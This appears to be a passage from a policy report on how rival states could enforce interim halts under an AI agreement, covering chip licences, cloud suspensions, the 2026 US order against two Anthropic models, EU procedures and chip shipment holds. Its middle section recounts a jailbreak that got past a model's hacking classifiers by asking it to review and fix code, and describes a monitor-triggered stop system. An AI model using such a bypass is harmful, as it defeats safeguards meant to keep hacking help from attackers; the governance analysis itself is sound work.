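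The public learned of the restart only on 23 October. The day before, the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research had described weaknesses they found in OpenAI's internal systems during a review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had patched the ones affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A company can restart on its own judgment and announce it three weeks later, but under an agreement the rival government would have to know the same day, and inspectors would have to confirm beforehand that the conditions for restarting were met.

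Anthropic's delay is a milder kind of halt. Its pre-training run had not started, so there was no checkpoint to protect, and its chips could do other work. Smaller internal research continued, and the company moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' abilities to security and safeguards, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). Dario Amodei said that the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress on security by January. States could similarly ban new large runs while inspectors check a site. This would be less disruptive than switching the site off, but it would not help if the suspected run were already under way.

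In November, OpenAI also introduced a faster switch for its own use, called Control Room. This central service must authorise every research job before a model can produce output. When a monitoring system triggers a stop, Control Room withdraws the job's authorisation, and the output ends within 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, all requests are denied. Raj (2026) reports in *Stopped in 35 secs* that it already runs across the company's research infrastructure.

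Control Room works much like a licence that expires every few seconds, and it can stop one job while others on the same chips continue. It probably wouldn't stop pre-training, in which a model learns from existing data and doesn't need to generate anything. Because OpenAI holds the key, a foreign government that relied on Control Room would have to trust the company it suspects.

### The power to switch off a rival's chips

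The most serious objection to licences and embedded switches is that they can be used as weapons. A country that can withhold approval can shut down another country's research, businesses and perhaps military systems, and it could do so in a crisis over something else. O'Gara and colleagues warn that centralised control over chips could bring its own risks, including overreach that hinders lawful business and restricts personal freedom. Other countries also have reason to fear a secret second key, since an American company designs most AI chips.

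On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in the H20, a chip the company had designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export rules. Some members of the US Congress had been calling for exported chips to include location tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that they had no kill switches either and should never have them, because hackers and hostile governments would find and exploit any built-in way to disable a chip.

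Supporters of licensing can partly answer this by pointing out that a back door is secret and controlled by one side, whereas the parties to an agreement would know about a licensing system and could share the keys. Petrie suggests that independent auditors check the design, then take apart a sample of finished chips to look for unauthorised changes. Different batches could have different keys, so that one stolen key would not unlock or endanger them all. Companies might welcome the mechanism if it let them sell chips that export rules would otherwise block.

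But Reber's objection also applies to an openly declared switch, because someone can steal a key or pressure its holder. Audits can show that a chip has no hidden switch only if both countries trust the auditors and the factory. Given the H20 episode, China seems unlikely to accept American-designed chips that need regular approval from abroad unless it also holds a key to American chips, which Washington would presumably dislike just as much.

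A sealed power-down is easier for the host to accept because its own staff cut the power and can restore it if the other side abuses the procedure. Restoring it would mean visibly breaking the seal. The accuser gets less certainty than a cryptographic lock would give it, but it also gains no standing power over its rival's economy. A sealed power-down is probably the better choice for the first years of an agreement, except at the very largest clusters, where a training run can cross a limit before anyone cuts the power.

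The other objection is that the same chips often serve lawful users. A halt at the hypothetical data centre would stop any secret training run, but also every service its customers depend on. In the same article, Scher and colleagues offer a less drastic option, in which the inspectorate limits the speed of the connections between chips. Because training depends on heavy traffic between chips, such a limit could block large training runs while chatbots and other services continue. O'Gara and colleagues similarly suggest that an expired licence could reduce a chip's abilities instead of stopping it. The inspectorate could give the operator a few hours to move essential services elsewhere, although any notice also helps someone who wants to move a checkpoint.

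Partial limits are more complicated to verify than a complete shutdown, and limits on communication between chips may eventually become less effective if better training methods need less of it. Partial limits suit a site where inspectors already work and the suspicion is weak. A complete shutdown makes more sense at a site that the operator never declared, where the case for protecting its customers is much weaker.

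False alarms in the mechanism would also hurt lawful users. O'Gara and colleagues point out that a small rate of false alerts per chip can become a problem in a cluster of thousands. If a faulty licence check stopped each chip once every ten years, a cluster of 10,000 chips would have nearly three stops a day. Checkpoints would limit the damage, as they do with ordinary breakdowns, but each accidental stop would reduce the goodwill that a deliberate halt depends on.

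## Suspending cloud computing and access to models

Powering down a data centre stops everyone who uses it. If the suspected computing runs on rented chips, the company that owns them can often suspend one customer without interrupting the others. A developer that hosts a finished model on its own servers can withdraw access to it. Either step takes hours at most, because the company does it with its own software.

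### What a cloud provider can see and cut off

A cloud provider rents out computers that stay in its own data centres. It can see which account rents which machines, how hard the chips are working, how much data passes between machines and who pays, all without opening the customer's files. This is usually enough to notice a large training run, but not to rule out an innocent explanation such as a scientific simulation.

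Small customers often share a server, but the provider's software ties each virtual machine to an account and can stop one without affecting the others. A customer training a large model normally rents whole servers, which are easier to suspend separately. Suppose the hypothetical data centre whose traffic tripled over a weekend belongs to a cloud company, and one customer rents 4,000 of its 10,000 chips. The company could trace the traffic to that customer's servers and suspend them while the other 6,000 chips kept working. At the speed assumed earlier, 4,000 chips need 69 hours to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so a provider that acted on Monday morning might still stop the training before it reached that total.

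The order of the steps matters, because switching off a rented machine erases its memory and often its fast local disks:

1. The provider stops the account from renting more machines and cancels its login keys.
2. It cuts the machines off from the outside network, so that nobody can copy a checkpoint elsewhere.
3. It copies the disks and then stops the machines.
4. It locks the stored files against changes and deletion until the check ends.

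To lift the suspension, the provider restores the keys and the customer restarts from its last checkpoint. If the provider has rented the chips to someone else, the customer may wait weeks for replacements. Holding 4,000 chips idle for ten days to prevent this would cost $1.9 million to $2.9 million at 2025 rental prices.

Suspending access fails when the provider is on the suspect's side, for instance because the suspected state owns it. It is most useful against a customer who rents chips in another country. Such a customer may also hide behind a shell company, and the provider's records would then show little about the customer beyond its payments.

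### Two suspensions by Microsoft in 2025

In July 2025 Microsoft cut off services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, a few days after the European Union sanctioned it. Nayara lost its email and said it could no longer reach its own data. It sued in the Delhi High Court, pointing out that neither Indian nor American law required the cut-off, and Microsoft restored the services after about a week.

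The second suspension took much longer to start. On 6 August 2025 the Guardian and two Israeli outlets reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals intelligence agency, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft opened a review, and on 25 September it disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services. Its president, Brad Smith, said that the reviewers had relied on Microsoft's own business records and had not read the customer's content. Microsoft did not set conditions for restoring the services and has not announced their restoration.

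By then, according to the Guardian, the unit had already moved the data out of Microsoft's data centre, within days of the first article. A provider that spends seven weeks on a review before it suspends anything gives the customer seven weeks to move its data. Under an interim measure, the provider would freeze the files first and review them afterwards, though Nayara's week without email shows how this can harm a customer when the provider acts too hastily.

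### Who the customer is

US law does not yet settle how much cloud providers must know about their foreign customers. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would make American providers verify the identity of foreign customers and their real owners. Providers would also have to report foreign customers who train large models that could help with cyberattacks. The department had still not made the proposal final in January 2025, when Donald Trump revoked the executive order behind the rule's AI reporting requirement.

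Even as proposed, the reports would come too late to stop a run, because providers would have 15 days to file them and a large cluster could finish the run in that time. The identity checks would be more useful because providers would do them before any suspicion arose.

It is also disputed whether renting out computing counts as an export. In its published opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department treated remote access to cloud software as outside export controls, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Remote Access Security Act, a bill pending in Congress in June 2026, would give the department power over such access, but the department acted that month as if it already had that power.

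### The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one model. Mythos 5, which is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws, went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work. Fable 5 was open to the public and had much stronger safeguards. The most important were classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests which look like hacking.

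Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a jailbreak, a way around these safeguards. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on 11 June during a call about something else, and then told the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Officials spent part of the next day pressing Anthropic to withdraw the model.

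Anthropic did not agree, and at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June it received a letter from the Commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. The letter required it to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign national anywhere. US export law treats giving technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The Commerce Department had already used such letters to control chips.

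Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Users had lost access by about 10 pm. Nationality is hard to establish because many requests don't come from a person logging in. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) points out that requests also come from companies' internal tools and automated agents, and the employee behind them is unknown.

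On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign staff, and to its own foreign employees. The list included over 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Fable 5 stayed unavailable until Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days. It returned to Anthropic's own services on 1 July, and later to the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

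### How much notice the company had

The press gave figures from 90 minutes to 24 hours, and they measure different things. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source at Anthropic who said the government called at 1 pm and gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down, without giving details of the threat. The letter came almost three hours after that deadline and included no grace period. Anthropic took a little over four and a half hours to comply.

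In Politico's account, *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), officials described a frantic 24-hour effort to persuade the company. But according to the same account, senior officials met on Friday morning and tried to reach Dario Amodei only afterwards. A person close to the company put the first request at around noon. The 24 hours therefore seem to include the government's own deliberation, and the company probably had about five hours between the first request and the order.

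The two sides also disagree about what happened in those hours. A senior White House official said the government had begged Anthropic to cooperate, while the company's side remembers only a deadline. According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, officials felt the company had brushed off their concerns, and a source close to Anthropic denied it ever refused to fix anything. No recording or written request has settled the disagreement. A treaty would need to require that the first warning be written and timestamped.

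### What the government suspected and what the company answered

The government reportedly argued that the jailbreak gave the public the hacking abilities that Anthropic itself had called too dangerous to release. Officials told Fox Business that five other companies had also found a workaround, and a White House official told Politico that the National Security Agency (NSA) had looked at Amazon's findings. At a hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, said that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call", according to S&P Global (2026). Jassy spoke to Bessent on Thursday and the letter went out on Friday afternoon, so any evaluation of the jailbreak itself must have taken about a day.

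Officials had worries besides the jailbreak. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reports a suspicion that a China-linked group had used Mythos. Anthropic said the White House never raised this in the talks about the order. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA had been pushing for emergency controls before Fable 5 was released. If these worries contributed to the decision, proving the jailbreak harmless would not have cleared the company.

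In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same night, Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. The technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and it had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. Other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without any bypass. Anthropic also argued that no developer can prevent every jailbreak, so the same standard would stop almost all new releases.

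Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), posted on 30 June, is more detailed than the first statement and slightly less favourable to the company. It adds that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. But when Anthropic ran the same task on eight other models, all of them could produce the same demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

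If that is right, the suspension took very little ability away from attackers. But these are the company's own tests, and it had a great deal of money at stake. Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security, read the Amazon report after Anthropic chose to show it to her, and she also thought the government had overreacted. The government has not published evidence that would let outsiders judge, so the suspicion appears to have been weak, but nobody has formally shown it to be a false alarm.

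### The order judged as an interim measure

The order restricted access to a released model inside one legal system. It did not stop any training, and Anthropic had not broken any agreed limit. One government raised the suspicion, imposed the restriction, tested the remedy and decided when to lift the restriction, and it could prosecute the company for disobeying. No party to a treaty would have that power over another state. The case is still useful evidence about how a fast restriction works once it is in place.

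About a day passed between Jassy's call and the letter, and the models were off that evening. A suspension that fast would come just in time for a training run on 10,000 chips, but far too late for one on 100,000. It helped that one American company held the model on servers that it controlled or could get switched off. Such an order can't recall a model whose weights anyone can download.

Lutnick's order barred foreigners from using the models, but Americans lost access too, which may have been intended. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that when Amodei called to say the order meant taking the models offline, Lutnick answered that this was the goal. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* reports that more than a hundred technology and security executives wrote that defenders had lost the best models for finding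 flaws in their own systems.

The list of 26 June suggests a narrower measure, approving named organisations and their employees without having to determine each user's nationality. Anthropic had only given Mythos 5 to partners it knew by name, so the government could perhaps have exempted trusted partners on the first day. A list would have been much less practical for Fable 5, which had an enormous number of users.

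The letter had no expiry date, and its controls applied "until further notice", which meant until the department sent another letter, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* (2026). One of the letter's two legal bases is a statute that allows "interim controls" on emerging technologies, but that term did not set a time limit. Lutnick also did not state any conditions for release. Officials and advisers gave conditions to the press instead, and these kept changing. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) reports the first version, and Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports the version from three days later.

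| Date | Who described the condition | What would end the restriction |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | An administration official | The government strengthens the defences of its own systems, perhaps within weeks |
| 13 June | David Sacks, an adviser to Trump | Anthropic fixes the bypass |
| 15 June | A source familiar with the administration's thinking | Models that can't be jailbroken or, failing that, a better attitude |
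| 26 June | Lutnick, for Mythos 5 only | Appropriate safeguards, for approved organisations |
| 30 June | Lutnick, for both models | Anthropic's commitments on security and on future releases |

Anthropic could do nothing about the first condition, and perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably impossible. Herrera and Nolan write that the talks had reached an impasse by 16 June. In a letter dated 18 June, four members of Congress, two from each party, asked the department for its release criteria, its timeline and the name of whoever would decide (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026). They wanted an answer by 26 June.

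The check carried out during the suspension addressed a different question from the one that had prompted it. Anthropic sent engineers to Washington, where specialists from the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, examined the company's changes. They rejected the first fixes, according to the US official quoted by Axios. Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, and the agencies approved it one after another. The government therefore verified a repair, but did not say publicly whether Fable 5 had ever been more dangerous than the models that stayed online.

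Lutnick cited more than the repair when he lifted the order. He wrote that Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for these and future models (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). He reserved the right to reimpose the controls if the company failed to meet its commitments or circumstances changed. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that it was not immediately clear which changes had persuaded officials.

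Anthropic presented the arrangement as cooperation and had long favoured government testing, so it may not have minded much. But a company whose best product stays suspended has a strong reason to accept whatever is asked. Because the letter set no release conditions, the government could ask for promises about models that did not exist yet. Between rival states, this is arguably the episode's most dangerous feature, because a government that expects a "temporary" halt to end only in new concessions will resist the first halt. An interim measure should therefore list in advance the facts that will end it, and the accuser should not be able to add to that list later.

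Some of the order's effects were not reversed. Customers lost 18 days of access. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June and argued that each day damaged its business, according to Gizmodo's *Someone Is Suing the U.S. For Making Them Go Without Anthropic's Fable*. Fable 5 returned in a more restrictive form, with a new classifier that diverts more harmless coding requests to the older Opus 4.8. On 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating access to Mythos 5 for its other partners at home and abroad.

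Foreign customers also learned that Washington could switch the models off. Sobhan reports that European lawmakers called this a "kill switch" and a reason for the EU to secure its own AI. In *US government order forces commercial suspension of two frontier AI models*, Hengesbaugh, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, advises companies to consider using several models in case one becomes unavailable. Lifting a restriction doesn't undo these precautions, and each one makes the next suspension a little less effective.

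### The European Commission's powers

The European Union has written the steps down beforehand. Its AI Act sets duties for developers of general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task and which other companies build into their products. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, has had the power to enforce them. The route to a restriction looks like this:

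1. The Office asks the developer for documents and information. It may first open what the Act calls a structured dialogue.
2. If the answers are insufficient, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, the Office may evaluate the model itself after consulting a board of member states. A panel of independent scientists can prompt this with an alert. The Office can demand access to the model, including its source code, and has to give its reasons and a deadline.
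3. The Commission may then ask the developer to comply with its duties, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the developer offers commitments that deal with the risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

The developer normally has at least ten working days to respond before the third step. If Washington had followed that rule from 12 June, the period would have ended on 26 June, the day it partly lifted its order. In urgent cases the Commission can act first and hear the developer afterwards. A developer that refuses access or ignores a measure risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

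Under the Act, the Commission can ask a developer to reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". Oddly, the Act does not set this condition for a restriction or recall, which need only be necessary and appropriate. A cautious Commission would evaluate first anyway, since the developer can challenge the measure in the EU's courts.

This procedure gives the company written reasons, a hearing and a known route to a settlement, none of which Anthropic had in June. It is much slower, and it includes no true interim measure. The EU's law on online platforms, the Digital Services Act, lets the Commission order temporary measures in urgent cases when there appears at first sight to be a violation. The AI Act has no equivalent for general-purpose models, and its clause on restrictions sets no end date.

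The Commission's powers also don't cover training. It can limit a model on the EU market, but the developer can keep running its chips and doing research elsewhere. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a training run passing 10²⁵ FLOP, or of knowing that it will. At the speed assumed earlier, 10,000 chips do that much computation in 11.6 days, so the notice could arrive after the run had finished.

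## Holding shipments of chips

A hold keeps new chips from reaching a suspected buyer, whereas licences, seals and suspended accounts act on chips already in use. A government, a customs office or a supplier stops the shipment until someone has checked the suspicion. If the check clears the buyer, the shipment goes ahead and the buyer has lost only time. Nobody has to enter the suspected country, and no customer there loses a service, but a hold takes months to have much effect.

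### What a hold can and cannot stop

A hold would make no difference at the hypothetical data centre whose traffic tripled over a weekend, because its 10,000 chips could pass 10²⁴ FLOP in 28 hours without any deliveries. Cutting off spare parts would reduce the site's computing capacity very slowly. Assuming one chip in ten failed each year, it would lose about 19 chips a week.

A hold is more useful against a country that is secretly trying to overtake a rival during a pause. In Gan's model, computing power doubles every six months. If deliveries stop for *t* months, the country has 2^(−*t*/6) times the computing power it would otherwise have had. It has 11 per cent less after one month, 29 per cent less after three months and 50 per cent less after six.

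Holding manufacturing inputs takes even longer to have an effect, because a factory can keep using the machines it already has. The effect also lasts longer. Scher and colleagues point out that an AI chip is useful for only a few years, whereas chipmaking equipment adds to a country's chip supply for many years.

A hold on shipments can work because the chip supply chain has few suppliers. Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could halt all production of new frontier AI chips if they had to, since only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory these chips need and only TSMC packages them at scale. But a hold does not affect chips that somebody has already hidden. Epoch AI attributes to China 1.1 million of the chips it could not link to a particular owner.

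### Tracked transfers in the draft agreement

The draft by Scher and colleagues would make a hold easy to start. A country must give the inspectorate at least 14 days' notice before it moves AI chips, at home or abroad, and must wait for approval. Inspectors may watch the move. Article VI then sets a starting position for each kind of sale:

| Goods | Buyer in a member country | Buyer outside the agreement |
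|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Presumption of approval | Presumption of denial |
| Equipment for making AI chips | No presumption; the Executive Council must agree by consensus | Presumption of denial |

The inspectorate can hold a shipment of chips simply by withholding its approval. The draft sets no deadline for an answer and does not specify what evidence outweighs the presumption, so a shipment could be held indefinitely without anyone calling it a hold.

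The notice period could keep some holds from delaying shipments. If the accuser objects as soon as the notice arrives and the Council acts at once, the six days for clarification and access will end before the chips are due to leave.

For manufacturing equipment, the consensus rule favours the accuser. Washington could keep a lithography machine from a Chinese factory for years by not agreeing to the sale. The rule also covers sales inside a member country, so Beijing could do the same to a factory in Arizona. The Council is supposed to judge the risk that the buyer will divert the equipment or leave the agreement, but a member that refuses doesn't have to prove anything.

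Article VI also stops production at any factory that the inspectors can't track, until the inspectorate declares the tracking acceptable. Like the power-off rule for data centres, this halt doesn't require an accusation, and the factory's operators know what will end it.

### The Unverified List

The United States has long restricted foreign buyers because it could not check them. In end-use checks, its officials visit some buyers of controlled goods to confirm that they exist and use the goods as declared. When a check fails, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control office, can put the buyer on its Unverified List.

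Putting a buyer on the Unverified List is milder than holding its shipments. Exporters can no longer use exceptions to the licence rules for that buyer, must get a signed statement from it before sending goods that need no licence, and must file electronic export records, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Exports Restricted to Eight Entities Added to Unverified List*. Under the harsher Entity List, exporters need a licence, which the government usually refuses.

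In China a check depends on the Ministry of Commerce, which was slow to arrange them. Nazak Nikakhtar, a former Commerce official, recalled that the ministry sometimes allowed only half a day, as Export Compliance Daily (2022) reports. On 7 October 2022 the Bureau therefore gave foreign governments a timetable:

1. US officials request a check.
2. If the host government's inaction has prevented the check after 60 days, the Bureau can add the buyer to the Unverified List.
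3. After another 60 days of inaction, it starts the process of moving the buyer to the Entity List.
4. If a check succeeds, the buyer comes off the Unverified List.

The Bureau added 31 Chinese firms to the Unverified List that day and removed nine. For firms already listed, the second 60 days began at once, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists*. Ten weeks later, 25 Chinese firms had passed their checks and been removed. The Bureau announced in *Commerce Adds 36 to Entity List* (2022) that it was moving nine Russian firms to the Entity List because the Russian government had kept preventing the checks.

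The Bureau kept adding firms to the list and removing others. It added 32 firms in 11 countries in March 2023, according to Thompson Hine's *BIS Adds 32 Entities and Persons to Unverified List* (2023), and removed 33 in August, 27 of them Chinese. That December it removed four Chinese firms, and Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Removes 4 Chinese Companies From Unverified List* (2023) reports better cooperation from Beijing. Within days the Bureau added 13 other Chinese firms, according to Thompson Hine's *BIS Adds 13 Chinese Entities to Unverified List* (2023). In October 2024 it added eight firms and removed two, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Updates Unverified List With 8 Additions, 2 Removals* (2024).

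The Bureau claims in *Commerce to Remove 33 Parties from the Unverified List* (2023) that its timetable led directly to the checks in China. The timing supports this claim for the first ten weeks. Diplomacy may explain some of the later removals, since the August announcement came less than a week before Commerce secretary Gina Raimondo travelled to Beijing. Russia, already under heavy sanctions, had little trade left to protect and did not agree to checks. So a restriction that is lifted after an inspection can lead the host government to allow one, at least where that government wants the trade.

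The policy is harder on the firms. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to the Unverified List* (2023) acknowledges that a buyer can be listed because its government ignored a letter, or because officials could not find it at the address on the export papers. Passing a check may not protect a firm from restrictions either. In December 2022 the Bureau moved two Chinese firms, the memory maker YMTC and the equipment maker SMEE, from the Unverified List to the Entity List for reasons unrelated to any check.

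### Orders to suppliers and the Sophgo halt

Commerce can also stop a supplier by letter, as it did with Anthropic in June 2026. In September 2020 it told Applied Materials, an American maker of chip-making equipment, that certain sales to the Chinese chipmaker SMIC now needed a licence because of the risk of military use. Commerce added SMIC to the Entity List three months later. Applied Materials then routed equipment worth about $126 million through its South Korean subsidiary, partly because it feared losing SMIC to competitors. It agreed in February 2026 to pay $252 million, according to Mondaq's *Export Enforcement Update*. A hold on one supplier gives it a reason to evade the hold if its competitors can still sell.

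In the best-documented hold on AI chips, the supplier, TSMC, stopped the shipments itself. In October 2024 TSMC learned that the Canadian firm TechInsights had taken apart a Huawei AI processor, the Ascend 910B, and found a TSMC chip inside. US rules bar TSMC from making chips for Huawei. TSMC alerted the American and Taiwanese authorities and at about the same time stopped deliveries to a customer, which sources in the Taipei Times (2024) identified as Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. Sophgo denied doing any business with Huawei.

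In November Commerce widened the restriction by ordering TSMC to stop shipping to China any chips of seven nanometres or finer that could be used for AI, according to Claims Journal (2025). On 16 January 2025 the Bureau put Sophgo and 15 other firms in China and Singapore on the Entity List.

Its notice, *Additions to the Entity List* (2025), cites their work on advanced chips for Chinese weapons and surveillance, their sales to public security agencies and a "risk of diversion to Huawei". It does not state that Sophgo had passed chips to Huawei. The hold therefore became a lasting restriction without a public finding on the suspicion that started it. A committee of government departments can add a firm to the Entity List by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one.

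TSMC acted quickly once it knew, but most of the chips had already gone. Lennart Heim, then a researcher at RAND, estimated that TSMC had made nearly three million chips matching Sophgo's design and that they probably ended up with Huawei. The January listing let goods already in transit arrive until 18 February. That may be fair to traders, but an interim hold can still stop goods in transit.

In April 2025 two people familiar with the investigation told Reuters that TSMC might face a penalty of $1 billion or more. No such penalty seems to have followed by mid-2026. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) ranks Applied Materials' $252 million penalty as the second largest in the Bureau's history, after the $300 million Seagate paid in 2023. The more durable result is a January 2025 rule that requires chip factories to vet their customers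 and report on them.

### Holds on AI chips in 2025 and 2026

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip to China. The government said the chips might end up in Chinese supercomputers, but there was no buyer to inspect and the restriction had no end date. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion, mostly for stock and purchase commitments it could no longer use. In July the government said it would grant licences, and in August Donald Trump confirmed that Nvidia and AMD would give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from such sales. He later announced a 25 per cent share for the more powerful H200. In January 2026 the administration moved some advanced chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, with conditions on security and testing.

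The government imposed the hold, lifted it without checking for a violation and arranged to be paid for the release. A state that can charge for releasing goods gains from holding them even when it no longer suspects anyone.

Trade talks also affected the Entity List. In September 2025 the Bureau extended it to companies at least half owned by listed firms, which covered an estimated 20,000 more companies in China. China retaliated, and after Trump and Xi met in October, Commerce suspended the extension for a year and paused new export controls on China, according to *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (Koren and Spicher, 2026). The government had added firms every 35 days on average from 2018 to 2024, but it then added none for at least eight months. According to Miller & Chevalier, it added 143 names and removed one between March 2025 and June 2026.

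### Customs holds under the TRIPS agreement

Trade law has dealt with accusers who profit from delay for much longer. Under TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, customs officers can hold imports that a trademark or copyright owner suspects of being counterfeit or pirated. The owner is often the importer's competitor and may gain from the hold whether or not it is right. Articles 51 to 56 set out the procedure:

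1. The owner applies in writing, describes the goods and gives enough evidence to show an infringement at first sight.
2. The authorities may demand a security, a deposit large enough to protect the importer and prevent abuse. It must not be so large that it unreasonably deters owners from applying.
3. Customs holds the goods and promptly notifies both sides.
4. The owner has ten working days from its notice to start legal proceedings or obtain an order that prolongs the hold. Otherwise customs must release the goods, if they meet the other import conditions. The authorities can extend the deadline by ten working days in appropriate cases.
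5. If proceedings have started, the importer can ask for a review and has a right to be heard.
6. The authorities can order the owner to compensate the importer, the consignee and the owner of the goods for a wrongful detention. They can do the same if the goods went free because the deadline passed.

Under the American timetable for end-use checks, the restriction gets harsher if the foreign government does nothing for 60 days, whereas under TRIPS the goods are released if the complainant does nothing for ten working days. Each rule puts pressure on the party whose delay could otherwise decide the case. An AI agreement needs both kinds of rule, since either the accuser or the suspect can stall.

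The rules don't prevent every abuse. In December 2008 Dutch customs stopped a consignment of losartan, a blood-pressure drug, on its way from India to Brazil. The drug was under patent in the Netherlands but not in India or Brazil. The goods went back to India after about 36 days, and in 2010 India and Brazil brought complaints at the World Trade Organization. AI chips also pass through third countries, so an agreement would have to settle whether a transit state may hold them.

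### Ships boarded on suspicion

A warship normally may not board another country's merchant ship on the high seas. Article 110 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea allows exceptions where there is reasonable ground to suspect, for example, that the ship is engaged in piracy or slave trading, or has no nationality. Officers first check the ship's papers and search further only if the suspicion remains. If the suspicion proves unfounded, the ship must be compensated for any loss or damage, provided that it "has not committed any act justifying" the suspicion.

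Carrying chips is not on the list, so the article gives no power to stop a chip shipment, though it does offer a model for compensation. Its proviso would suit an AI agreement well, because an operator who had switched off a power meter could not claim compensation for the hold that followed, even if inspectors later found no forbidden training.

For other cargoes, the warship's government has to ask the ship's home state for permission to board, and the reply may be slow. The United States has therefore signed boarding agreements with several states where many ships are registered, aimed at shipments of weapons of mass destruction. Under its 2004 agreement with Liberia, the United States may treat two hours of silence as consent. A 2005 protocol to the convention on crimes against shipping lets states accept a similar rule with four hours. The four hours start only when the home state acknowledges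 the request, so the rule has no effect if it never does.

### What a hold on AI chips could copy

The table compares the TRIPS deadlines with the American ones. The middle column applies the formula above to a hold that stops all deliveries. The last column shows the rental value lost on one shipment of 10,000 H100s, at $2 to $3 per chip per hour.

| Length of hold | Computing power the country lacks at the end | Cost of holding one shipment |
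|---|---|---|
| 10 working days (TRIPS) | 5% | $7 million to $10 million |
| 20 working days (TRIPS, extended) | 10% | $13 million to $20 million |
| 60 days (first US period) | 20% | $29 million to $43 million |
| 120 days (both US periods) | 37% | $58 million to $86 million |

An expiry date is the easiest safeguard to copy. A hold of ten working days would last more than twice as long as the draft agreement's six-day procedure, and would barely change how much the country can compute. As under TRIPS, the accuser should have to take a formal step to extend the hold, here a request for an inspection. The request should be enough even if the Council hasn't approved the inspection. Otherwise the suspected country could veto the inspection and collect its chips when the hold expired. The deadline should also be paused while the host refuses access.

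If a hold has an expiry date, some chips will go to an actual violator. That risk is tolerable if the chips go to a declared site, where inspectors can still have them switched off. Chips bound for an unknown address may disappear, so the deadline should release goods only to a monitored facility. This condition would also replace a TRIPS rule that lets importers in some patent and chip-design disputes free their goods by paying a security, because money can compensate a patent owner but can't undo a training run.

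A security deposit from the accuser would be up to $20 million for a 10,000-chip shipment held for 20 working days. It would ensure there is money for compensation, but would hardly restrain the United States or China as accusers. A smaller country with a well-founded suspicion might be unable to afford the deposit, and a common fund could lend it the money.

Compensation costs about the same when the suspicion is wrong and nothing when it is right. It is harder to decide who should pay when an inspection is inconclusive. Under Article 110, a ship is compensated only if the suspicion proves unfounded, so it would get nothing. Under TRIPS, the complainant may have to pay whenever it lets the deadline pass. An accuser that had to pay after every inconclusive inspection would hesitate to act on intelligence it can't reveal. Splitting the cost of these inspections seems a reasonable compromise,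 though a guilty operator that hid the evidence well would recover half its losses.

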